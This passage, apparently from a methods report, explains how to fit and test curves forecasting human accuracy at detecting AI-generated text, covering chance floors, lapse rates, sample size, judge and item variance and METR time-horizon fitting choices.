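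The slope changes so much because researchers usually fit these curves by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the curve under which the observed answers are most probable. A curve that predicts 99.9% correct gives a single error a probability of 0.1%, and one that predicts 98% gives it 2%, 20 times as high. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the only way to lower the prediction for the easiest block is to flatten the curve.

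In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, fixing the lapse rate λ at zero made slopes up to 30% too shallow. Collecting more trials narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value without reducing the bias. Fixing λ at a small number such as 0.02 worked only when the true lapse rate was within about 0.01 of it. Wichmann and Hill recommend letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06, and treat a higher rate as a sign that something went wrong with the experiment.

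Prins (2012) could not reproduce the finding that a free lapse rate removes the bias. He found systematic biases in both the position and the slope of the curve. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these functions, this can happen because data with few or no trials near ceiling performance contain almost no information about the lapse rate. The fit can then assign it nearly any value. Letting λ vary therefore helps only if the series includes some work that attentive people would almost always judge correctly.

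The GPT-3 news-article study included deliberately bad control articles, which people judged with 86% accuracy. This makes a ceiling of 100% doubtful, although the other 14% of judgments weren't necessarily all lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* separates lapses, which would remain at any signal strength, from errors on the easiest items tested, which may occur because those items aren't easy enough.

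The ceiling has little effect on a forecast for stronger models. A logistic curve fitted to the eight GPT-3 accuracies, with a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 100%, has a slope of 0.93 per tenfold increase in parameters and predicts 51.1% accuracy for a model with 1 trillion parameters. Lowering the ceiling to 86% makes the slope 14% steeper but changes the prediction only to 51.0%, because the prediction is near the floor.

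### A wrong floor

An error in the floor directly affects the forecast, as in the earlier example with four model generations, and it also affects the slope. Wichmann and Hill note that maximum likelihood is as sensitive near 0% as near 100%, so in yes-or-no tasks a floor fixed too low distorts the slope in the same way as a ceiling fixed too high.

Suppose reviewers accept or reject work from six model generations, and their hit rates are 90%, 78%, 60%, 42%, 30% and 24%. These invented rates follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1.0 per generation and a floor of 20%, the reviewers' false-alarm rate. A forecaster who leaves out the floor and fits a straight line to the log-odds gets a slope of 0.69, which is 31% too shallow. For the eighth generation, the fitted line predicts a hit rate of 5%, while the true curve gives 21%. The fitted curve falls too slowly in the middle but ends far too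 low, because it keeps falling toward zero instead of levelling off at 20%.

According to *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999), researchers usually set the floor to the expected chance level and often don't verify how well it fits. In a detection study, they can check this by recording the false-alarm rate.

### Three curves through the GPT-3 accuracies

Brown and colleagues wrote that accuracy in their study seemed to be heading towards chance as models grew. They fitted a power law to their results, but in its plain form, a × N^(−b), a power law keeps falling towards zero, with no floor at 50%.

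The eight published accuracies allow a comparison with two other forms. One is a power law for the part of accuracy above 50%, which builds in the chance floor. The other is a straight line in d′, with d′ taken as 2 × z(accuracy). Least squares against the logarithm of the number of parameters gives the following curves, with N in billions of parameters:

- power law in accuracy: accuracy = 64.3% × N^(−0.046)
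- power law above chance: accuracy = 50% + 13.1% × N^(−0.32)
- straight line in d′: d′ = 0.77 − 0.35 × log₁₀ N

The two power laws are fitted by least squares, the first to the logarithm of accuracy and the second to the logarithm of the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%. With each tenfold increase in parameters, accuracy falls by a tenth of its value on the first curve, the part above 50% falls by slightly more than half on the second, and d′ falls by 0.35 on the third.

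| Curve | 125M (measured: 76%) | 175B (measured: 52%) | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | Reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in accuracy | 70.7% | 50.8% | 46.9% | 42.2% | about 250 billion |
| Power law above chance | 75.6% | 52.4% | 51.4% | 50.7% | never |
| Straight line in d′ | 70.6% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 37.5% | about 150 billion |

The highest and lowest curves are 2.8 points apart at 175 billion parameters, 7 points apart at 1 trillion and 13 points apart at 10 trillion. At 10 trillion, one curve puts people's accuracy at chance, while another implies that they mislabel five articles in eight.

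The measured accuracies don't show which curve is right. The root-mean-square error is 3.3 points for the power law in accuracy, 3.2 for the power law above chance and 3.5 for the line in d′. Most of this error comes from scatter in the data. People scored 61% against the 350M model and 68% against the larger 760M model, so any curve that never rises must miss one of the two by at least 3.5 points. The power law above chance fits the smallest model much better than the other two curves do, but it fits the 350M model worst of the three.

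The large differences in the forecasts come mainly from the floor. The straight line in d′ is a psychometric function, a cumulative normal curve with γ and λ both set to zero. Replacing it with a logistic curve that has the same floor and ceiling barely changes the forecasts, which become 44.1% at 1 trillion parameters and 37.2% at 10 trillion. With the floor at 50%, a logistic curve predicts 51.1% and 50.5%, within 0.3 points of the power law above chance. Forecasters should therefore focus on choosing the floor rather than on choosing between a logistic curve and a power law.

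A parameter count is a poor axis for the models of 2026, so these figures are not forecasts for any of them.

### Fixing the floor or estimating it

A forecaster can fix the floor in advance or estimate it along with the other parameters. Perception researchers usually fix it, often with good reason. For example, *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* fixes it at 50% for a task in which people compare two angles, because people would have to guess if the angles were identical.

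The argument is weaker for authorship detection, where accuracy can fall below chance. Estimating the floor allows for this, but the estimate can be very uncertain.

The curves below all have the form accuracy = floor + A × N^(−b), fitted by least squares to accuracy itself, not its logarithm. The best fit to the GPT-3 data has a floor of 48%, but much lower floors fit almost as well, so the floor is uncertain.

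| Floor | Exponent b | Typical miss | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 3.3 points | 46% | 42% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 3.1 points | 49% | 46% |
| 48% (best fit) | 0.23 | 3.1 points | 51% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 3.1 points | 52% | 51% |

The exponent can compensate for a wrong floor within the range of the data, because a curve with a low floor and a slow decline looks much like one with a high floor and a fast decline until detection rates get close to the floor. Only two of the eight models have detection rates within five points of 50% (55% and 52%), and just one of those has more than 13 billion parameters. Two or three more models with several hundred billion parameters would have made the floors much easier to distinguish than any number of additional small ones.

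Fixing the floor at 50% hides this uncertainty but does not remove it. The forecast for 10 trillion parameters then has a narrow interval around 51%, but that interval is only as reliable as the reason for choosing 50%. The GPT-3 articles meet the conditions given earlier for a floor at chance. When the case for 50% is weaker, the forecaster can fit the curve with several plausible floors and report how much the forecast changes.

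### Why not to take logs of accuracy minus 50%

The power law above chance is easy to fit in a spreadsheet, because the logarithm of (accuracy − 50%) falls in a straight line. But zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the fit has to leave out any result at or below 50%.

Leaving out results below 50% biases the remaining ones upward. Suppose people are really at 50% against several strong models, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points. About half of the results will be below 50% by luck, and the rest will average 51.2%. The forecaster would conclude that people can still tell the texts apart slightly. The problem is worse if people really score below chance. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests, the two results with a persona, 44% and 27%, would be dropped, leaving four results between 62% and 79%. Brown and colleagues mention that many individual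 participants scored below 50%, so a fit to individual scores would lose a lot of data.

Logarithms also give too much influence to results just above the floor. The published 52% for the largest GPT-3 model could be anything from 51.5% to 52.5% before rounding, which puts the exponent between 0.36 and 0.30. Rounding the smallest model's 76% changes the exponent by less than 0.002. At 54%, the top of the largest model's 95% interval, the exponent would be 0.24. At 49%, the bottom of the interval, it couldn't be calculated, because 49% is below the floor.

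Fitting the curve directly to the accuracies avoids both problems, and most statistical software can do it. This gives an exponent of 0.28 instead of 0.32. Fitting a straight line in d′ also retains results that fall below chance.

### Plateaus and the Akaike criterion

A logistic curve flattens gradually as it approaches the floor. The alternative is a *piecewise-linear* curve, which is made of straight segments. Engels and colleagues used one to relate AI systems' skill in oversight games to their general capability. In their curve, skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, rises in a straight line, then flattens again when extra capability no longer helps. They tested this shape on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, and skill levelled off once models had found that strategy.

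Turned round for detection, the curve is

- detection = ceiling, if x is at most g₁
- detection = ceiling − slope × (x − g₁), if x is between g₁ and g₂
- detection = floor, if x is at least g₂.

The whole forecast depends on g₂, the capability at which detection stops falling. The data can determine g₂ only if some of the models have capability above g₂.

More flexible curves always fit at least as well as simpler versions of themselves, so a forecaster needs a rule for when an extra parameter is worth having. Engels and colleagues chose between a straight line, a line with one plateau at either end and a line with both, using the *Akaike information criterion*:

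AIC = 2 × (k − ln L).

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve. The preferred curve is the one with the lowest AIC. Each additional parameter adds 2 to the AIC, so it lowers the AIC overall only if it raises ln L by more than 1. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* applies the same kind of test to the psychometric function, adding lapse parameters only when they improve the AIC or a related criterion.

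For a least-squares fit to n points, the AIC is n × ln(S/n) + 2k, apart from a constant, where S is the sum of squared residuals. The table gives the AIC for three curves fitted to the GPT-3 accuracies, all straight against the logarithm of the model's parameter count.

| Curve | k | S | AIC | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 94.1 | 23.7 | 45.1% | 38.6% |
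| Line with an estimated plateau | 3 | 84.0 | 24.8 | 52% | 52% |
| Line with a plateau fixed at 50% | 2 | 88.0 | 23.2 | 50% | 50% |

If the forecaster estimates the plateau's height from the data, the straight line has the lower AIC, and it falls to 38.6% at 10 trillion parameters. Only the 175B model is on the plateau, so the estimated height is that model's score, and the improvement in fit is too small to offset the AIC's penalty for another fitted parameter. If the forecaster fixes the plateau at 50%, the curve needs no extra parameter and has the lower AIC. The ranking of the two curves changes because of what the forecaster assumed before looking at the data.

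Neither preference is strong, because the best and worst curves in the table differ by 1.6 points of AIC, and differences under about 2 are usually too small to rule out any curve. The AIC is also calculated only from models that people have already judged. A curve that fits those models well with few parameters can have the best AIC and still give an absurd forecast for the next model. The comparison is valid only if all the curves predict the same quantity. A forecaster can't compare the AIC of a fit to accuracy with that of a fit to the logarithm of accuracy unless both are put on the same scale.

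### How METR's time horizons changed with the curve

METR's time-horizon estimates use far more data than the GPT-3 study, but they also depend on the choice of curve. METR tests each AI model on about 230 tasks, usually several times each, and knows or estimates how long each task takes a person. It fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

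METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in this fit. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The strongest models are the most sensitive because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it includes few that these models usually fail. Most of their data are therefore on the upper part of the curve, where a small change in slope greatly shifts the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

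METR's standard curve also has a ceiling of 100%, with no lapse rate, although AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. To measure the effect, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, its top scorer at the time, and counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, making the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. Wichmann and Hill found the same problem with human observers.

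METR then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data, including a ceiling of 99.5%, curves with thicker tails, and smoothed averages that assume no formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% time horizon by a factor of about 2. The differences mostly fell within the published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. For example, using only the tasks that were never made public cuts the model's 50% time horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours.

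To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. Even with this much data, several curves did about equally well. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

Forecasters who have detection scores for several tasks or several groups of judges could likewise fit one slope to all of them and let only the position of each curve differ. This would make better use of small samples, but only where detection falls at a similar rate in every group. A shared slope would be a mistake for Russell and colleagues' five experts, since only one of them showed a clear decline.

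## Sample size, testing the fit and stating the forecast

The results that best show where a curve levels off are those close to the floor, and they require the most data.

### Judgements needed near a floor

If people are really right a share p of the time, the number of independent judgements needed to tell this from guessing is roughly

n = 2 / (p − 0.5)².

With that many judgements, a study has an 80% chance (its *power*) of finding a significant difference from 50% at the usual 5% level. Halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of judgements needed, as these more exact figures show.

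| True accuracy | d′ | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 50 |
| 60% | 0.51 | about 200 |
| 55% | 0.25 | about 780 |
| 52% | 0.10 | about 4,900 |

For the largest GPT-3 model, 71 people gave about 1,640 answers other than "I don't know". Even if all of these were independent, the study could reliably distinguish accuracy from guessing only if it was about 53.5% or higher. The measured accuracy of 52% is therefore compatible with both pure guessing and a small remaining ability to recognise the model's text. Comparing two models takes more data because both scores are uncertain. Telling 55% from 52% requires about 4,300 judgements per model.

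A result that doesn't differ significantly from chance is weak evidence of chance performance if the study was small. In *Can Humans Tell?*, about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements can have been about human texts. With so few judgements of human texts, the comparison between human and machine writing had 80% power only for a d′ of about 0.4 or more, which corresponds to 58% accuracy on an equal mix of the two. The published counts are also inconsistent, because the paper gives a minimum of five texts for each of its 1,054 participants, which would make over 5,000 judgements, not 2,318.

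A study needs a narrow interval around 50% to show that people are close to chance. About 2,400 independent judgements give an interval of plus or minus two percentage points.

In error detection, the hit rate may approach zero. If reviewers miss all of n flaws, the true hit rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Zero detections in 100 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a detection. A forecaster who enters the result as exactly 0% would overstate how far detection has fallen.

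### Repeated judgements by the same person

These numbers assume independent judgements, but most studies collect many from each person. Someone who is good at recognising AI text tends to be good at it on every item, so each further answer from that person adds less information. If each person gives m answers, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = number of judgements / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

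Suppose 80 people judge 25 texts each and the correlation is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so the 2,000 judgements count as about 900. Asking the same people for 50 judgements each would raise the effective number only to about 1,160. Recruiting 80 more people for 25 judgements each would raise it to about 1,820.

The published GPT-3 intervals give a rough idea of how strongly answers from the same person correlate. For the smallest model, 73 people gave about 1,740 committed answers, but the interval of 72–80% is as wide as one from about 450 independent answers, which implies a correlation of about 0.12. For the largest model, the interval is about as wide as independent answers would make it. This pattern would be expected if people differ in how well they spot clumsy writing but all score 50% when they are guessing. A researcher planning a series therefore needs more judges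 for the weak models than the simple formula suggests, although the strong models still need the most judgements.

### Differences between items

Judgements of the same item are also correlated, and recruiting more people doesn't fix this. Even people who can't tell human from machine writing may agree about which texts seem machine-written. For the largest GPT-3 model, the share of correct judgements ranged from 12% for the most deceptive machine-written article to 61% for the easiest.

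If every judge sees every item, the variance of the average score is approximately

(variance between judges) / J + (variance between items) / I + (remaining variance) / (J × I),

where J is the number of judges and I the number of items. The middle term depends only on the items. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points from one article to the next, 25 articles leave a standard error of 2 points even with a million judges. The 95% interval then extends at least 4 points either way, which is too wide to separate 52% from 50% or from 55%.

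If researchers ignore this term, adding judges makes them more confident in chance differences between their items. The false positive rate can approach 100%, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019). Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) studied the problem in brain imaging in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. In simulations with moderate differences between items, accounting for those differences reduced the measured effect, relative to its uncertainty, by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items.

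In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot, after about half of them were warned that a detection tool would scan their work. 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons between a warned writer's text and an unwarned writer's, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54.13% of the time. A binomial test gives p = 0.000243, but it treats the comparisons as independent even though only 21 writers produced the texts. If writers differ in how human they seem by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the result is no longer significant. It might then show only that a few convincing writers happened to receive the warning.

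Westfall and colleagues recommend using more items or giving different participants different items. If no two judges see the same item, an ordinary analysis that allows for differences between people is correct. Researchers can do this easily for the AI-written half of a detection study, because a model can write a new text for every judge, but finding enough comparable human texts is harder.

### Models with judge and item effects

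When judges and items overlap, researchers can estimate both kinds of difference with a *mixed model*. For judge j and item i from AI model k, a simple version is

log-odds of a correct answer = μₖ + uⱼ + vᵢ.

Here μₖ is the typical result for the AI model, uⱼ is how much better or worse than average the judge is, and vᵢ is how easy the item is. The software treats the judges and items as samples from wider populations and estimates how much those populations vary. To separate sensitivity from the criterion, researchers can predict whether the judge flags an item instead of whether the answer is correct, and include a term for whether the item is AI-made.

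A trend also needs a term for how far each AI model lies from the curve, for example because of its writing style or prompt. This term is wₖ in μₖ = a − b × capability + wₖ. Without it, thousands of judgements can make the slope look precise even though they cover only eight models. Collecting more judgements brings each point closer to its true height, but measuring how widely the true heights scatter around the curve requires more models.

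A mixed model can give a larger odds ratio than the raw rates do. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists identified 50.7% of one generator's X-rays as synthetic and 39.4% of another's. These raw rates give an odds ratio of 1.6, but the mixed model gave an adjusted ratio of 2.26, with an interval from 1.59 to 3.20. Part of the gap probably arises because the adjusted ratio compares similar readers and images, while the raw rates average over very different ones, which shrinks the difference. To forecast a group's average score from a mixed model, a forecaster should calculate predictions for the whole range of judges and then average them. Using only the typical judge would make the predicted decline too steep.

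*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that ordinary power formulas don't cover such designs. For reaction-time experiments, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. A right-or-wrong answer usually carries less information than a time in milliseconds, so a detection study may need more. Many evaluations use far fewer observations. The most common design for human ratings at a 2019 language-technology conference was three raters and 100 items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that this is too small unless the effect is at least a fifth of the rating scale.

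Researchers can also simulate the planned study many times with guessed values for all the variances and count how often the analysis finds the effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models' test scores, includes a simple version of this for items whose difficulty is shared between two models.

### Pooling published studies

Plotting published accuracies against the models' capabilities is a poor substitute for running an experiment, because the studies are hard to compare. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. Ramos did not calculate a pooled effect, because the studies differed too much in their designs, participants and measures. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* calls earlier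 studies "incomparable in almost every aspect".

Those differences can easily produce a false trend. Ramos found accuracy significantly above 50% in all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. If the studies of newer models included more text, a pooled graph would show falling detection even if people did equally well with every model. Instructions also affect accuracy. In one of the studies, it was 85% when participants knew that their conversation partner might be an AI system and 52% when they did not.

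The number of significant results depends on how the reviewer measures uncertainty. Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, however many items each had judged. In one study, two raters recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so the result doesn't count as above chance. Using the number of judgements would have made many intervals too narrow.

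A single large study can avoid some of these problems. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants judged 500 texts, half of them human-written, in 10 genres. A quality check removed about 1,200 judgements and left 7,943, or about 37 per person and 16 per text. Accuracy was about 59%. If judgements by the same person and judgements of the same text both had a correlation of 0.05, the 7,943 judgements would be equivalent to about 2,200 independent ones, and the interval would be roughly 57–61%. The result is therefore clearly above chance, unlike that in *Can Humans Tell?* from the same year.

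The 59% is an average over different language models. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that accuracy depended on which model had written the text and on the genre, with factual and structured formats easier to identify. Fitting a trend would require separate results for each model within the same genres.

### Using the same judges for every model

If the same people judge every model's work, differences in their skill largely cancel out in comparisons between models. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when they don't. The data are old but include the same model in two separate rounds of judging.

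In one detection game, students read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and had to say when the text changed from human to machine writing. They got five points for choosing the exact sentence and fewer the later they guessed. Random guessing would have earned 1.31 points a round. On short stories, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, was clearly harder to detect than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million. Players averaged 1.65 points against GPT-2 XL and 2.26 against GPT-2 small.

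A later round compared GPT-2 XL with GPT-3.

| Recipes | Average points, first round | Average points, second round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| GPT-3 | not tested | 1.60 |

In the second round, GPT-3 scored higher than GPT-2 XL, which would mean it was easier to detect. Comparing GPT-3's second-round score with GPT-2 XL's first-round score would suggest the opposite, because GPT-2 XL's score fell by 0.64 points between rounds, slightly more than the gap between the small and large GPT-2 models on stories. Since GPT-2 XL was in both rounds, a researcher can use it as an *anchor* and compare GPT-3 only with the anchor's score from the same round.

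Dugan and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL. The recipe result had a p-value of about 0.02, which would pass the usual 5% test on its own. But it was one of seven comparisons, and *Holm's procedure*, a standard correction, requires the smallest of seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Dugan and colleagues mainly blame the game, which reveals one sentence at a time, and say that comparing the best models this way could take orders of magnitude more data. Their intervals imply that detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 1,200 independent rounds per model, and a difference of 0.05 points about 20,000.

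Asking every participant to judge every item soon becomes too much work. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a study of answer quality rather than detection, 47 people each rated ten models' answers to 62 questions, giving 620 ratings per person over two to four weeks. Forty-seven was the largest group the researchers could recruit for this task. Judges' accuracy also changes as they work. In *Can Humans Tell?*, it improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, as participants increasingly answered "fake".

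A practical compromise is to give each person about 30 items, a few from every model, in random order. If everyone saw the models from weakest to strongest, fatigue would look like an effect of capability. The researcher can keep some items as anchors for later rounds and replace the rest. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new items for replications, because the original result may come from peculiarities of the first set of items.

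### When ordinary judges reach chance

Once ordinary judges score about 50% against several models in a row, their scores no longer show whether the models are still improving. Researchers can make differences between models measurable again by changing the task, the length of the texts or the judges.

Experimenters can choose a task in which the models still make recognisable mistakes. Dugan and colleagues' players scored 2.00 against GPT-2 XL on recipes, compared with 1.79 on news and 1.65 on stories. Readers could check each step of a recipe against the list of ingredients, and they cited common-sense errors 26% of the time, compared with 10% for news and stories. In error detection, if the hit rate is near zero, planting larger errors similarly makes detection easier.

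Longer texts give judges more evidence. If each passage added the same amount of independent information, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of passages. A d′ of 0.1 on one passage would become 0.5 on 25 passages by the same author, and accuracy would rise from 52% to 60%. Passages by one author share a style, so the real gain is probably smaller. The GPT-3 follow-up with 500-word articles found no gain, but its interval was 48–57%. The square-root rule predicts an accuracy of only 53% for these articles, and the follow-up was too small to detect that gain.

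Training has mixed results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study in which training raised accuracy against GPT-3 only to about 55%. Dugan and colleagues told one group of students that their extra credit depended on their score and gave them a guide to typical machine errors. This group improved over time and a group with neither did not, but the design can't separate the guide's effect from the reward's. People with long experience of AI text, like the expert detectors described earlier, may offer a much wider range.

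A more sensitive test can greatly reduce the number of judgements needed. In an invented example, trained judges reading long texts have three times the d′ of ordinary readers with short texts on each of three older models. If ordinary readers have a d′ of 0.1 on a new model, the trained judges should have a d′ of 0.3, or 56% accuracy. Telling that from chance takes about 550 independent judgements, compared with 4,900 for ordinary readers. Converting the result back to ordinary readers assumes that the ratio of three still holds for the new model. It may not, since trained judges can keep using signs that ordinary readers never notice. Researchers should therefore run both tests on several models before dropping the less sensitive one.

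### Predicting a model left out of the fit

A forecaster can test a curve by leaving out the most capable model, fitting the curve to the others and predicting the missing result. The table shows the results of this test for the three curves from the previous section. The prediction intervals assume that the left-out model scatters around the curve as much as the others do. The last column shows the same test one step earlier, with only the six smallest models used to predict the 13B one.

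| Curve | Prediction for 175B | 95% prediction interval for 175B | Prediction for 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in accuracy | 48.9% | 38–63% | 57.1% |
| Power law above chance | 53.4% | 51–62% | 58.5% |
| Straight line in d′ | 45.7% | 28–64% | 55.9% |
| **Measured** | **52% (49–54%)** | | **55% (52–58%)** |

For the 175B model, the power law with a floor at 50% comes closest to the observed 52%, missing by 1.4 points. The plain power law misses by 3.1 points and the straight line in d′ by 6.3. The detection rates for the seven smaller models scatter so widely that all three prediction intervals include 52%, so the result is compatible with all three curves, although the errors seem to favour the chance floor.

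When the 13B model is left out instead, the ranking reverses. The straight line in d′ is closest, and the power law with a chance floor is furthest. The ranking depends mostly on whether the left-out model happens to lie above or below the general trend.

A guess of 50% for the 175B model would have missed by only 2 points and been closer than two of the three curves. A forecaster should always include such a baseline, along with the guess that the next model will score the same as the last. Anyone who already knows that the largest model scored 52% has a reason to choose a 50% floor before starting the test, so the floor's success is not a true prediction.

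A better test would use several new models, with predictions written down before anyone judges the models' work. It should also check the intervals. If 95% intervals miss three of the next five results, they are too narrow, even if the central forecasts look reasonable.

### Stating the forecast

A usable forecast names the measure, the judges, the kind of work and the model it applies to. It then gives a result for each defensible curve and axis, with the assumption behind each. For GPT-3, the previous section's fits support a statement like this:

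*If a model of the same family had 1 trillion parameters and wrote the same kind of news article, ordinary American readers would judge about 50–51% of articles correctly if accuracy cannot fall below chance. If it can, the central forecast is about 44–47%.*

None of the assumptions supports the 48% that comes from averaging these predictions. The forecast also has to include the uncertainty within each curve. The straight line in d′ predicts 44%, with a 95% prediction interval from 29% to 60%. The data therefore hardly constrain the forecast unless readers accept a chance floor on other grounds.

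Turning a capability level into a date adds another source of error. If the best model now has capability C₀, capability grows by g points a year and detection reaches some threshold at C*, then

years until the threshold = (C* − C₀) / g.

Suppose a fit puts the threshold at 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a standard error of 8 points. The best model scored 167 in September 2026, and growth of 14.5 points a year would cover the remaining 23 points in 1.6 years, by about April 2028. The threshold's standard error translates to 8 / 14.5, or about 0.55 years, in the forecast date. If the growth rate has a standard error of 3 points a year, that contributes about 0.33 years. Together they give the date a standard error of about 0.64 years and a 95% interval from around the start of 2027 to the middle of 2029.

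The true interval is longer on the late side, because growth of 20.5 points a year would bring the threshold forward by about half a year, while growth of 8.5 points would delay it by more than a year. Errors in the growth rate matter more for distant thresholds. If the threshold is 46 points away instead of 23, their contribution doubles to about 0.66 years and exceeds the error from the fit. A forecaster should therefore give the capability level as well as the date, so that readers can update the date when growth changes. The formula gives the date for the best available model, and an organisation whose models are a year behind it would reach the threshold about a year later.

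The forecast should also name a result that would count against it. For example, someone who expects detection to level off at chance might say in advance that accuracy reliably below 47%, with ordinary prompts and a balanced set of texts, would show that the floor is wrong.

### Recognising an unsound trend

Readers can check a published trend without repeating the analysis. Any of the following signs is a reason to ask for more information before relying on the trend.

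| Sign | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| A falling hit rate without a false-alarm rate | People may have become less willing to flag items, with no loss of sensitivity |
| "Not significant" reported as "at chance" | The study may have been too small, or may have included too little human work |
| Narrow intervals from a handful of items | The analysis probably treated repeated judgements as independent |
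| New judges, tasks or prompts for each model, and no anchor | The change may come from the study instead of the models |
| No results at or below chance | A logarithm or a selection rule may have removed them, leaving an average that is too high |
| One curve, one axis and one exact date | The forecast leaves out the largest uncertainties |
| Counts of people, items and judgements that don't fit together | The data may contain errors, or the description may be wrong |

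If a paper reports each model's score, readers can also refit the curve with one model removed at a time. In the GPT-3 data, leaving out the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, reduces the fall in d′ per tenfold increase in parameters from 0.35 to 0.25. The decline remains, but nearly 30% of its steepness depends on that one model, the furthest from any being forecast.
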